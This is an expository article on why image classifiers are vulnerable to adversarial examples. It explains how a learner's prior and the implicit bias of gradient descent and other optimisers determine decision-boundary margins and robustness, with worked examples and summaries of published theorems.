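# How a Classifier's Prior Shapes Its Robustness to Adversarial Examples

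## Priors, decision boundaries and adversarial examples

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example a photograph to "cat" or "dog". Its decision boundary is the surface in the space of all possible inputs where the assigned class changes. Image classifiers trained in the ordinary way label new photographs very accurately, but someone who knows how such a classifier works can usually find a change to a photograph, often too small to see, that moves it across the boundary. An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly changed on purpose so that a classifier mislabels it. Researchers have studied the problem since 2013 and still disagree about its cause. One possible cause is the learner's prior, which is the weight it gives each possible classifier before it sees any data.

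### Two boundaries that fit the same data

Suppose a training set has two points in the plane, (−1, 0) with the label "minus" and (1, 0) with the label "plus". The vertical axis separates them and passes at distance 1 from each. Rotating that line about the origin by 84 degrees gives another line that separates the points, but passes only about 0.1 away from them. Both lines have perfect training accuracy. If every future input also falls on the horizontal axis, both have perfect test accuracy too. More data of that kind would give no reason to prefer either line, so the choice has to come from the learner.

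Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, analyzed boundary tilting for linear classifiers in any number of dimensions. If the data has no spread along some direction, tilting the boundary along it shrinks every point's distance to the boundary by the same factor and changes no label. Real data has a little spread in every direction, so they also considered normally distributed points with variance 1 along one axis and one millionth along another. Increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of these points but brings a typical point about six times closer to the boundary. Images have many low-variance directions; for example, the corner pixels of scanned digits hardly vary.

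### Measuring robustness

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out the usual formal definition, in which a changed input x′ is an adversarial example for x if it lies within some small distance ε of x and the classifier gets it wrong. The definition assumes that such a small change doesn't alter the true class.

The attack norm defines how this distance is measured. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, and the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. A change can be small in one norm and large in another. A standard l-infinity test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, lets each of an image's 3,072 colour values move by up to 8/255 of its range. If every value moves that far, the change has an l2 length of about 1.7, more than three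 times what the standard l2 test on the same photographs allows. A claim that a classifier is robust therefore means little unless it specifies the norm.

The robust radius of an input is the distance, in a stated norm, to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. In the example above, the upright line gives both training points an l2 robust radius of 1 and the tilted line gives them 0.1. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under the worst change of a stated size. Some papers instead report an attack success rate, which *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) defines over only the inputs that the classifier labels correctly before the attack.

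### The discovery, and the explanation from linearity

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. They searched for the smallest change r to an input x, measured in l2 norm, that makes the classifier give x + r a chosen wrong label. The exact minimum is generally too hard to find, but an approximate search succeeded for every network and sample they tried. Random noise did far less damage. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a classifier still got about half the images right under noise that made the digits hardly readable, but it got none right under targeted changes roughly a sixteenth as large.

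Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including networks trained on a separate half of the data. Szegedy and colleagues described these results as a failure of the "smoothness prior", the assumption that points very near a training image share its label. They suggested that the cause was low-probability "pockets" scattered finely through the input space, but did not explain why training would produce them.

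Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed nearly the opposite: networks are too linear. A linear classifier computes a score w·x from a weight vector w. If an attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε, the most damaging change is r = ε·sign(w), and it moves the score by

w·r = ε·m·n

where n is the number of coordinates and m the average size of a weight. Since n can be very large, many changes too small to notice add up to a large one. For a network the same idea gives the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that moves every coordinate by ε in whichever direction increases the training loss. With ε = 0.25 on digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1, the attack raised the error of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%.

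The attack works, but later research has weakened the case for its explanation. Tanay and Griffin pointed out that the ordinary score w·x also grows with n, so the ratio between it and the change caused by the attack stays the same. When they enlarged the digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side, the changes needed to fool a linear classifier looked just as large as before. They also built image classes on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that an input and its adversarial example lie on one linear piece of the network. It found that they do not, and that the network was less linear in the attack direction than in random ones. A one-step attack needs only a gradient that points roughly the right way, so its success is weak evidence for the explanation.

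Goodfellow and colleagues made another observation that has held up better. A deep network, unlike a shallow linear model, can represent a function that stays constant around each training point and still separates the classes, but ordinary training does not require it to learn such a function.

### Priors, written down and otherwise

Bayes' rule says how a prior and a training set D combine. For each possible classifier f,

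P(f | D) ∝ P(D | f) · P(f)

or in words, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. Suppose the training labels contain no errors. Then the likelihood is 1 for every classifier that reproduces all of them and 0 for every other. Among the classifiers that survive, the data changes nothing about their relative standing: if the upright line began with 200 times the weight of the tilted one, it ends with 200 times the weight.

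Most learners never compute a posterior, so it helps to use the broader term "inductive bias", which covers everything in a learner that makes it prefer one classifier over another that fits the data equally well. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, gives an example from curve fitting. Someone logs how energetic they feel for a few days, joins the readings with straight lines and extends the outermost lines indefinitely. The result is reasonable near the readings, but far from them it rises or falls forever, however many readings there are, because the method can hardly produce anything else.

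The learners that matter most here are neural networks. The simplest nonlinear kind in common use is the two-layer ReLU network, which computes

f(x) = v₁·max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₖ·max(0, wₖ·x + bₖ)

and assigns a class by the sign of the result. ReLU is the name of the function max(0, z). Each term is zero on one side of a flat surface and slopes on the other, so f is a patchwork of linear pieces and its decision boundary is made of flat facets. Gradient descent finds the weights. It starts from random values θ₀ and repeats the step

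θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η∇L(θₜ₋₁)

where L is the loss, a measure of error on the training set, and η is the step size. Networks often have far more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit perfectly. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, surveys what decides between them.

The regulariser is the part of a classifier's training that comes closest to an explicit prior. Weight decay adds a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the loss. With the logistic loss, the usual one for two classes, minimising the sum amounts to maximising the posterior under a Gaussian prior on the weights, centred on zero. When Szegedy and colleagues raised λ from 0.0001 to 1 in linear digit classifiers, the average change per pixel needed to fool the classifier on every training image grew from 0.062 to 0.14. Test error also rose, from 7.4% to 20%, so the stronger preference for small weights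 made these classifiers harder to fool but much less accurate.

Initialization scale, step size and architecture have similar effects, though people rarely think of them as priors. Vardi describes a simple regression model in which each effective weight is a difference of two squares. Training from tiny initial values finds the solution that fits the data with the smallest l1 norm, which tends to use few inputs, while training from large ones finds the solution with the smallest l2 norm, which spreads weight over many. Gradient descent with step size η cannot settle stably where the loss's curvature exceeds 2/η, so a large step rules out sharp minima. Linear networks that can represent exactly the same functions learn different ones depending on how their layers connect, which the margin theorems make precise.

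"Prior" is a slightly loose term for all this. Vardi reports that for a single ReLU neuron trained on squared error, there is no non-trivial function of the weights that gradient descent always minimises among the solutions that fit the training data. In that case, the preference among solutions depends on the data as well as the learner, and no fixed weighting over classifiers captures it exactly.

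### Where the fault may lie

A trained classifier may be accurate but fragile because of the task itself. The classes may be so close together, or the features that separate them so easy to alter, that even the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error, has a small robust radius at most inputs. In that case, no prior would help without a loss of accuracy. Human vision is some evidence against this for photographs, since people cope with changes that reduce a classifier's accuracy to chance. However, Carlini and colleagues note that people given very little time also seem vulnerable to some adversarial examples.

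A classifier may instead be vulnerable because its training set is too small or too narrow to identify an accurate and robust boundary, even though one exists. Adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on separate data, which is evidence against blaming an unlucky sample. But all samples of that size could still lack the same information about the boundary.

The cause may instead lie in the learner's preference, with training ending at a fragile boundary even though a robust one also fits the training data, as with the tilted line. Vardi considers it unclear why gradient methods tend to produce fragile networks even where robust ones exist, and suggests looking at implicit bias, the part of the inductive bias that comes from the training algorithm. The sample and the learner's preference can both contribute, because a prior affects the boundary only where the data doesn't determine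 it. The field has not settled the question. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write that researchers have struggled "even to fully understand why these vulnerabilities exist".

### Adversarial training

The most reliable known way to make a network more robust is to train it on worst-case altered inputs, in place of the originals or alongside them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a problem with two layers:

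minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + r, y) ]

Here y is the true class of x. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training against that attack. The attack used is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that increases the loss and then moves the result back inside the allowed distance. In the two-point example, adversarial training with ε = 0.5 rules out the tilted line because it now makes errors. The method thus adds constraints where the original data had none, but doesn't change the learner's prior.

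Mądry and colleagues' best networks reached robust accuracies of 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. Robust training also needed larger networks than ordinary training does, which suggests that a robust boundary can be more complicated than one that merely separates the data. The best CIFAR-10 model listed in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) has 75.28% robust accuracy at the 8/255 setting and 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images, about six points below the best ordinary classifier. Across 186 adversarially trained models, Bunzel found an average loss of 3.5 to 17.5 points in accuracy on unaltered images, depending on the dataset and norm, compared with ordinary models of the same or a related architecture. In its review of these defences, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that robustness to one type of attack does not carry over to others.

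### Why weak tests mislead

Nobody can compute the robust accuracy of a large network exactly. Attacks give only an upper bound, because a stronger attack might succeed where they failed. Random testing is even less reliable. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion trials. Certification gives a lower bound by proving that no adversarial example exists within some radius of an input. A common method is randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over noisy copies of the input, but the radius it certifies is typically smaller than changes that people would not notice.

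A classifier can also defeat an attack without being any more robust. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant leaves every label and robust radius unchanged, but the gradient of the usual loss then rounds to zero on a computer, so PGD has no direction to follow. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) showed that dividing the scores of a published CIFAR-10 defence by a constant made the attack far more effective.

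This was a common failing. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven seemed strong because their gradients were unusable. New attacks defeated six of these completely and the other in part, while Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training held up. Authors then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. Even so, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they attacked, nearly all of which had been tested in this way.

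Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. On more than 50 published models, it gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built the field's standard leaderboard on it. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test, and passing it does not replace testing with an attack designed for the specific defence. Tramèr and colleagues held that such attacks cannot be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) now scores language models on that task, which involves writing attack code and refining it against each defence. Tailored attacks matter for claims about priors because a new architecture or explicit prior may change a classifier's gradients without moving its decision boundary, and a standard attack can then overestimate the classifier's robust radius.

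## Proofs that the training method decides which margin is large

Theorems about linear classifiers are some of the clearest evidence that a learner's preference affects robustness. Researchers have proved which boundary each of several common training methods approaches when a flat boundary can separate the training data. That boundary determines which kind of attack the classifier resists best.

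### What gradient descent converges to

A linear classifier gives a point x the score w·x. It labels a training point xᵢ, whose true label yᵢ is +1 or −1, correctly if yᵢ(w·xᵢ) is positive. Its l2 margin is the smallest value of yᵢ(w·xᵢ) over the training points, divided by ‖w‖₂, which equals the Euclidean distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. Multiplying w by a positive constant doesn't move the boundary, so w can be rescaled to make the smallest value 1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖₂, so finding the largest margin means finding the smallest weights for which every yᵢ(w·xᵢ) is at least 1. The support vector machine, an older classifier, solves this problem directly.

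Logistic regression has no such goal. Its loss on a point is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = yᵢ(w·xᵢ), and this keeps falling as s grows. On separable data, gradient descent never reaches a minimum and the weights grow without limit, but only their direction affects the labels. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to that of the largest l2 margin:

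w(t) = ŵ·log t + ρ(t)

Here t is the number of steps, ŵ is the solution with the smallest l2 norm, and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost every dataset. The result holds for any starting weights and any sufficiently small step size.

Gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin solution because the loss has an exponential tail. A correctly labelled point with a large s contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e⁻ˢ. If two points have s equal to 5 and 10, the first contributes about 150 times as much as the second. Once the weights have doubled, the values are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually only the points nearest the boundary matter, and the direction of w is given by a positively weighted sum of them, which is the condition that identifies the maximum-margin solution. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues,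 2018) showed that the result fails for losses with heavier tails.

Convergence is very slow. For almost every dataset, the error in the direction shrinks like 1/log t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. In the earlier example with training points (−1, 0) and (1, 0), suppose that training starts from the line tilted by 84 degrees, with a weight vector of length 10. Both points lie on the horizontal axis, so the vertical weight never changes, and the line straightens only because the horizontal weight grows. With the loss e⁻ˢ and a step size of 1, reducing the tilt to 45 degrees takes about 10,000 steps, and reducing it to 10 degrees takes more than 10²⁴. Smaller starting weights greatly speed this up, and Nacson and colleagues proved much faster convergence for step sizes that grow as the gradient shrinks. Still, a real training run may stop far from the limit the theorem describes.

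### Other training methods and their margins

Gradient descent belongs to a family of methods called steepest descent. Each step makes the change to the weights that reduces the loss fastest for its size, and the methods differ in the norm that measures size. The l2 norm gives gradient descent. The l-infinity norm gives sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. The l1 norm gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient.

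Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, proved a general version of the theorem for the exponential loss. Steepest descent in any norm approaches the largest margin relative to that norm. Among all weights that give every training point a value of at least 1, it finds those with the smallest norm. The step size must stay below a bound, because coordinate descent with no limit on step size can fail to reach that margin.

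Some methods have no such simple description. Gunasekar and colleagues showed that for AdaGrad, which gives each weight its own step size based on past gradients, the final direction can depend on the starting weights and the step size. The loss also matters, because with squared error, steepest descent in a general norm does not always find the smallest solution in that norm, even with infinitely small steps.

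For linear classifiers on separable data, choosing between gradient descent and coordinate descent amounts to choosing a prior, because each method has the same effect as a weak explicit penalty. If training minimises the loss plus λ‖w‖, the solution's direction approaches the one with the largest margin for that norm as λ shrinks to zero. Gradient descent without a penalty therefore approaches the same direction as training with an extremely weak l2 penalty, which corresponds to a very broad Gaussian prior. Coordinate descent likewise matches an extremely weak l1 penalty, which corresponds to a very broad Laplace prior.

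### Dual norms and the distance to the boundary

The robust radius of a linear classifier has an exact formula. Suppose an attacker may add a change r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε, in whichever norm the attack uses. The most that this can change the score is ε times

‖w‖\* = the maximum of w·r over all r with ‖r‖ ≤ 1

which is called the dual norm of w. The attack reaches the boundary when the change in the score equals the score itself, so

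robust radius of x = |w·x| / ‖w‖\*

The l2 norm is its own dual. The dual of l-infinity is l1, the sum of the absolute weights, which is the m·n in Goodfellow and colleagues' formula. The dual of l1 is l-infinity, because the best l1 attack puts its whole perturbation on the coordinate with the largest absolute weight.

A learner that keeps the l1 norm of its weights small therefore resists l-infinity attacks, and one that keeps the l-infinity norm small resists l1 attacks. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) combines this fact with the theorem on steepest descent. Coordinate descent converges to the linear classifier most robust to l-infinity attacks on the training points, gradient descent to the one most robust to l2 attacks, and sign gradient descent to the one most robust to l1 attacks. None of these methods requires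 adversarial training or an attack size chosen in advance. The guarantee covers only the neighbourhood of the training points, so robustness at new inputs still depends on how well those points represent the task.

### One dataset, three classifiers

A small example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the training set has two points. The "plus" point is (1, 0.1, …, 0.1), with one strong coordinate and 100 weak ones, and the "minus" point is its negative. Each solution below gives the "plus" point a score of 1.

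| Norm kept small | Training method | Strong weight | Each weak weight | l-infinity radius | l2 radius | l1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | gradient descent | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 1.41 | 2 |
| l1 | coordinate descent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| l-infinity | sign gradient descent | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 1.09 | 11 |

For gradient descent, the absolute weights add up to 0.5 + 100 × 0.05 = 5.5, so the l-infinity radius is 1/5.5, or 2/11. Coordinate descent puts all the weight on the strong coordinate, so its radius is 1. Sign gradient descent makes all 101 weights equal to 1/11, so they add up to 101/11 and the radius is 11/101.

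All three classifiers fit the data perfectly, yet their l-infinity radii differ by a factor of nine and their l1 radii by a factor of eleven. Each classifier is the most robust against a different one of the three attack norms.

The training method also affects ordinary accuracy. Suppose new inputs are copies of the two training points with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1 added to every coordinate. Accuracy then depends only on the l2 radius, and is about 92% for gradient descent, 84% for coordinate descent and 86% for sign gradient descent. Coordinate descent's classifier best resists l-infinity attacks but is the least accurate, because it gives no weight to a hundred weak but useful coordinates.

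### How adversarial training changes the margin

*Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) shows that, for linear classifiers on separable data, adversarial training by gradient descent with l2 attacks smaller than the largest l2 margin approaches the same boundary as ordinary gradient descent, since that boundary is already the most robust one in l2. But adversarial training can approach it much faster. If the attack size is just below the largest margin, with the gap chosen to suit the length of training, the error after T steps shrinks roughly like 1/√T instead of 1/log T, because the attacks keep the loss from vanishing so quickly and the weights grow faster.

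With other attack norms, the boundary itself changes. Training then converges to the solution of

minimise ‖w‖₂ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖\* ≥ 1 for every i

where ‖w‖\* is the dual of the attack norm. Gradient descent still favours weights with a small l2 norm, but now every point must keep a value of at least 1 after the worst allowed attack. Li and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to maximising a margin for a mixture of the two norms. As ε approaches the largest margin possible against the attack, the solution approaches the most robust one for that attack.

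In the example above, l-infinity adversarial training produces final weights proportional to the coordinates of the "plus" point after subtracting ε from each and setting any negative result to zero. With ε = 0.05, the weak coordinates keep some weight, and the l-infinity radius rises from 0.18 to 0.24. With ε = 0.09, it reaches 0.53. At ε = 0.1, the weak coordinates drop out and the radius rises to 1, ten times the attack size used in training. Meanwhile, the l2 radius falls from 1.41 to 1.

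If ε exceeds the largest possible margin, no linear classifier can withstand every allowed attack on the training points. The weights then settle at a finite size, and Li and colleagues proved that the result matches that of ordinary training with an explicit penalty on the dual norm.

The training method still matters under adversarial training. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) found that both the optimiser and the architecture can significantly affect the robustness of linear models. Their analysis covers steepest descent in general. It includes as a special case the earlier result that gradient descent leads to the weights with the smallest l2 norm that classify the training points robustly.

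### Extending the theorems to neural networks

The theorems extend to networks that are homogeneous, which means that multiplying all the parameters θ by a positive constant c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c:

f(cθ; x) = cᴸ·f(θ; x)

The two-layer ReLU network introduced earlier is homogeneous with L = 2, since doubling every weight and bias quadruples its output. Deeper ReLU networks are generally homogeneous only if they have no bias terms. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it, usually break homogeneity. The normalised margin of a homogeneous network is the smallest value of yᵢ·f(θ; xᵢ), divided by ‖θ‖₂ᴸ.

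Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training point is classified correctly, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. For ReLU networks, their proof covers gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They left open whether the direction of the parameters converges. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that it does for a broad class of homogeneous networks, including those with ReLU, convolutional and max-pooling layers. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends this convergence result to some non-homogeneous networks.

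The limit is weaker than in the linear case. Lyu and Li showed that the parameters approach the direction of a KKT point (named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker) of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖₂² subject to yᵢ·f(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i

For a smooth network, a KKT point satisfies all the constraints and also

θ = Σᵢ λᵢ·yᵢ·∇f(θ; xᵢ)

where the gradient is with respect to θ, no λᵢ is negative, and λᵢ is zero for every point whose value is above 1. Roughly speaking, no tiny adjustment can shorten θ without breaking a constraint, as far as a first-order calculation can tell. In the linear case, only the best solution passes this test. In a network, other solutions can pass it too.

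The same dataset provides an example. A network with two weights uᵢ and vᵢ for each input coordinate and the output u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂ + … can represent every linear classifier, with uᵢvᵢ as the effective weight on coordinate i. The solution with the smallest ‖θ‖₂² that fits the data puts all the weight on the strong coordinate. Its ‖θ‖₂² is 2 and its l-infinity radius is 1. But setting both weights of the strong coordinate to zero and giving each weak coordinate an effective weight of 0.1 also yields a KKT point, with a ‖θ‖₂² of 20 and an l-infinity radius of 0.1. Changing the two zero weights to a small value δ would improve the solution, but the gain is proportional to δ², so a first-order test does not detect it. In this simple network, gradient descent reaches the bad point only from special starting weights, such as zeros for the strong coordinate, but the theorem does not exclude such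 endpoints in general.

### Adam, Muon and a confusing name

Most large networks are now trained with optimisers other than plain gradient descent. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so it behaves somewhat like sign gradient descent. Muon makes all the singular values of each weight matrix's update equal. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) generalised the theorem for homogeneous networks to steepest descent in any norm. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) then proved similar results for these two optimisers. Adam approaches a KKT point of the margin problem with the l-infinity norm of the parameters in place of the l2 norm. For Muon, the norm is the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices, where a matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

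The proofs assume a decreasing step size, smooth activation functions and a direction that converges, so they don't fully cover ReLU networks. They also omit the small constant that Adam normally adds to prevent division by zero. Gronich and Vardi note that an earlier analysis kept this constant and found a bias toward the l2 margin, because the constant eventually outweighs the shrinking gradients. They consider their version closer to practice, where the constant is usually negligible throughout training. In their experiments with two-layer networks on 2,048 MNIST digits, Adam and sign gradient descent with momentum reached the largest l-infinity margins, and Muon reached the largest spectral margins.

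In this work, the "l-infinity" in "l-infinity margin" refers to the norm of the weights, not to robustness against l-infinity attacks. For a linear classifier, weights with a small l-infinity norm protect against l1 attacks, and in the example above they gave the worst l-infinity radius of the three. Li and colleagues instead name a margin after the attack norm, and *Flavors of Margin* describes the bias of Adam and sign gradient descent on linear models as one toward the "l1 margin", which is the same as a bias toward the l-infinity margin here.

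*From Geometry to Generalization* (Kim, Song and Yun, 2026) calculates the effect of this preference in linear classifiers with many classes, whose inputs scatter evenly around random class means. Adam's weights for each class approach the signs of that class's mean, as in the last row of the table, and end up at an average angle of about 37 degrees from the mean. A method that normalises the update for each class separately recovers the direction of the mean and is more accurate than Adam on noisy test inputs. This result concerns random noise, and Gronich and Vardi leave open what Adam's and Muon's biases imply for adversarial robustness in networks.

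### Why a large margin in the weights is not enough

For a linear classifier trained by gradient descent, the l2 margin is a distance between inputs and the boundary. In a network, the normalised margin compares the output with the size of the parameters and is less directly related to distance. If the output changes by at most K per unit of l2 change in the input, the robust l2 radius is at least the output divided by K. For fully connected ReLU networks, Lyu and Li note that the normalised margin is a lower bound on the robust l2 radius. They also observed that training for longer made their networks noticeably more robust to l2 attacks on both training and test images.

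The bound can be very small. In Lyu and Li's convolutional networks for MNIST, the normalised margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data, or 0.0012 with step sizes that grew as the loss fell. A network with a larger normalised margin can also have a smaller robust radius. In the network with two weights per coordinate, the solution that uses only the strong coordinate has a normalised margin of 1/2 and an l2 radius of 1. The solution with effective weights of 0.5 and 0.05 has a normalised margin of at most 1/11 but an l2 radius of 1.41. Gradient descent keeps the l2 norm of the parameters small in both kinds of model, but in this network that means keeping the l1 norm of the effective weights small.

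The preference also depends on the architecture. Nacson and colleagues report that gradient descent still approaches the largest l2 margin in fully connected linear networks of any depth. In two-layer linear convolutional networks, it instead favours classifiers whose weights have a small l1 norm after a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into frequencies. Faghri and colleagues proved that these classifiers are the most robust possible to attacks whose change to the input is limited at every frequency.

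For nonlinear networks, Soudry and colleagues pointed out that, except in special cases, nobody yet knew how a training method's bias toward certain parameters translates into a bias toward certain functions. Later proofs show that this bias can produce a fragile classifier. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness* shows that, on data made of nearly uncorrelated clusters, two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow generalise well but fail against small attacks, even though a much more robust two-layer network exists.

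## Proofs that gradient descent can pick a fragile boundary, and what changes its choice

For data that falls into well-separated clusters, researchers have worked out which fragile boundary a two-layer ReLU network learns through gradient descent, and why. They have also shown that a different activation function or more detailed labels can change which boundary the network learns, without adversarial training.

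### Two boundaries for the same clusters

Suppose the data forms K clusters in D dimensions. The cluster centres μ₁, …, μ_K have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other. K₁ of the clusters belong to the class "plus" and K₂ to the class "minus". The training labels give only the class, not the cluster. Each input is a centre plus random noise of length about α. The noise spreads evenly over all D dimensions, so its size along any one direction is about α/√D.

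Write cₖ for the inner product μₖ·x, which is the coordinate of x along the k-th centre. At the centre of a plus cluster, that cluster's coordinate is 1 and all the others are 0. Two ReLU neurons are enough to separate the classes:

A(x) = max(0, sum of the plus coordinates) − max(0, sum of the minus coordinates)

Each neuron points along the average of one class's centres. At a plus centre, the score is 1.

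An attacker can lower every plus coordinate by t and raise every minus coordinate by t. The score falls by K₁t + K₂t = Kt, while the change has an l2 length of t√K. The score reaches zero at t = 1/K, a step of length 1/√K. No shorter step works, because the score changes by at most √K per unit of distance. With 12 plus and 8 minus clusters, t is 0.05. The plus sum falls from 1 to 0.4, the minus sum rises from 0 to 0.4, and the robust radius is 1/√20, or about 0.22. The best linear classifier of the form w·x has the same radius at the centres, so the network's nonlinearity adds no robustness there.

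The nearest-cluster rule instead gives x the class of the cluster with the largest coordinate. After the attack just described, a plus centre still has a coordinate of 0.95 for its own cluster and only 0.05 for each minus cluster, so its label doesn't change. The smallest attack that reaches this rule's boundary moves the plus centre straight toward one minus centre. The centres are √2 apart, so the boundary is √2/2, or 0.71, away, however many clusters there are. With 200 clusters, the averaging network's radius would be 0.07, ten times smaller.

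Min and Vidal (2025) proved in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* that no classifier can be robust to attacks longer than √2/2 on this data. The midpoint between a plus centre and a minus centre can have only one label. If some plus cluster keeps the label "plus" at its midpoints with all the minus clusters, an attacker can flip every minus cluster. Otherwise, every plus cluster has a midpoint labelled "minus", so an attacker can flip every plus cluster. An attack of length √2/2 therefore succeeds on at least the smaller class's share of inputs, which is 40% in the example.

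The Bayes-optimal classifier compares the sum of exp(D·cₖ/α²) over the plus clusters with the same sum over the minus clusters. When D is large relative to α², the largest coordinate in each sum dominates it, so the classifier is almost exactly the nearest-cluster rule. Min and Vidal showed that the classifier's robust radius approaches √2/2 as D/α² grows, so accuracy and robustness don't conflict in this task. In high dimensions, the averaging network is also almost perfectly accurate on unaltered inputs, so test accuracy would not distinguish a network that had learned its boundary from one that had learned the robust boundary.

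### Training points at nearly right angles

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gave the first proof that gradient descent can pick a fragile boundary. The training points have length √d in d dimensions and lie at nearly right angles to each other. There can be at most about d/(3(p + 1)) of them, where p is the largest inner product between any two points.

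A robust network exists for such data. It has one neuron per training point, with a negative bias that keeps the neuron off at all the other points. Changing the network's prediction at a training point then takes a step proportional to √d. No network can improve on this by more than a constant factor, because the points are at most 2√d apart.

Gradient flow finds something else. Once the training loss is low enough, it approaches a KKT point of the margin problem, as Lyu and Li and Ji and Telgarsky had shown. Vardi and colleagues proved that every such point is fragile. If each class has a fixed share of the data, a single vector

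z = η·(y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₘxₘ)

with a length of at most a constant times √(d/m) flips every training point. The attacker subtracts z from the plus points and adds it to the minus points. The result holds for any network width and for any starting weights from which training reaches a low loss.

A small example from Vardi and colleagues shows why a preference for large margins can work against robustness. Take d training points, each with the value √d in one coordinate and zero elsewhere, half of them plus and half minus. Both of the following kinds of neuron, one per training point xⱼ, give scores of exactly +1 or −1 at every training point:

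max(0, 2xⱼ·x/d − 1)  or  max(0, xⱼ·x/d)

The version without biases has smaller parameters, so its normalised margin is larger. But each training point now lies exactly at the threshold where all the other neurons switch on. With d = 10,000, raising each of the 5,000 minus coordinates of a plus point by 0.04, a change of length 2.8, takes its score from 1 to −1. The biases let the other version withstand any change shorter than 50.

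The theorem covers only the training points, and only when there are fewer of them than dimensions. In simulations, Vardi and colleagues went beyond this limit, training on as many as d^1.5 random points in d dimensions, with d up to 1,000. At least 92% of the points had scores within 10% of the smallest margin, and one small change flipped all of those. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. But the labels were random, so the networks could not learn anything that would generalise to new inputs.

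### Clusters and new inputs

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new inputs by replacing single points with k clusters. The cluster centres have length √d, where d is the number of dimensions, and need only be nearly orthogonal. The training set needs about (ln d)² examples per cluster, which is about 48 when d is 1,000 and grows slowly with d. The training set can also be far larger than d.

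Under these conditions, every KKT point of the margin problem labels almost all new inputs correctly. But if each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a change of length at most a constant times √(d/k) flips the label of almost all these inputs. A network with one neuron per cluster withstands changes of up to √d/8. Dividing all lengths by √d gives the first bound the same 1/√K scaling as in the worked example.

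The harmful change is proportional to the sum of the plus centres minus the sum of the minus centres. Apart from its sign, it is the same for every input. It doesn't depend on the network either, so it works against every two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow could approach on this data, whatever the width, starting weights or training sample. Szegedy and colleagues observed that adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset. In this setting, the proof implies such transfer, because all the networks are sensitive to the same combination of centres.

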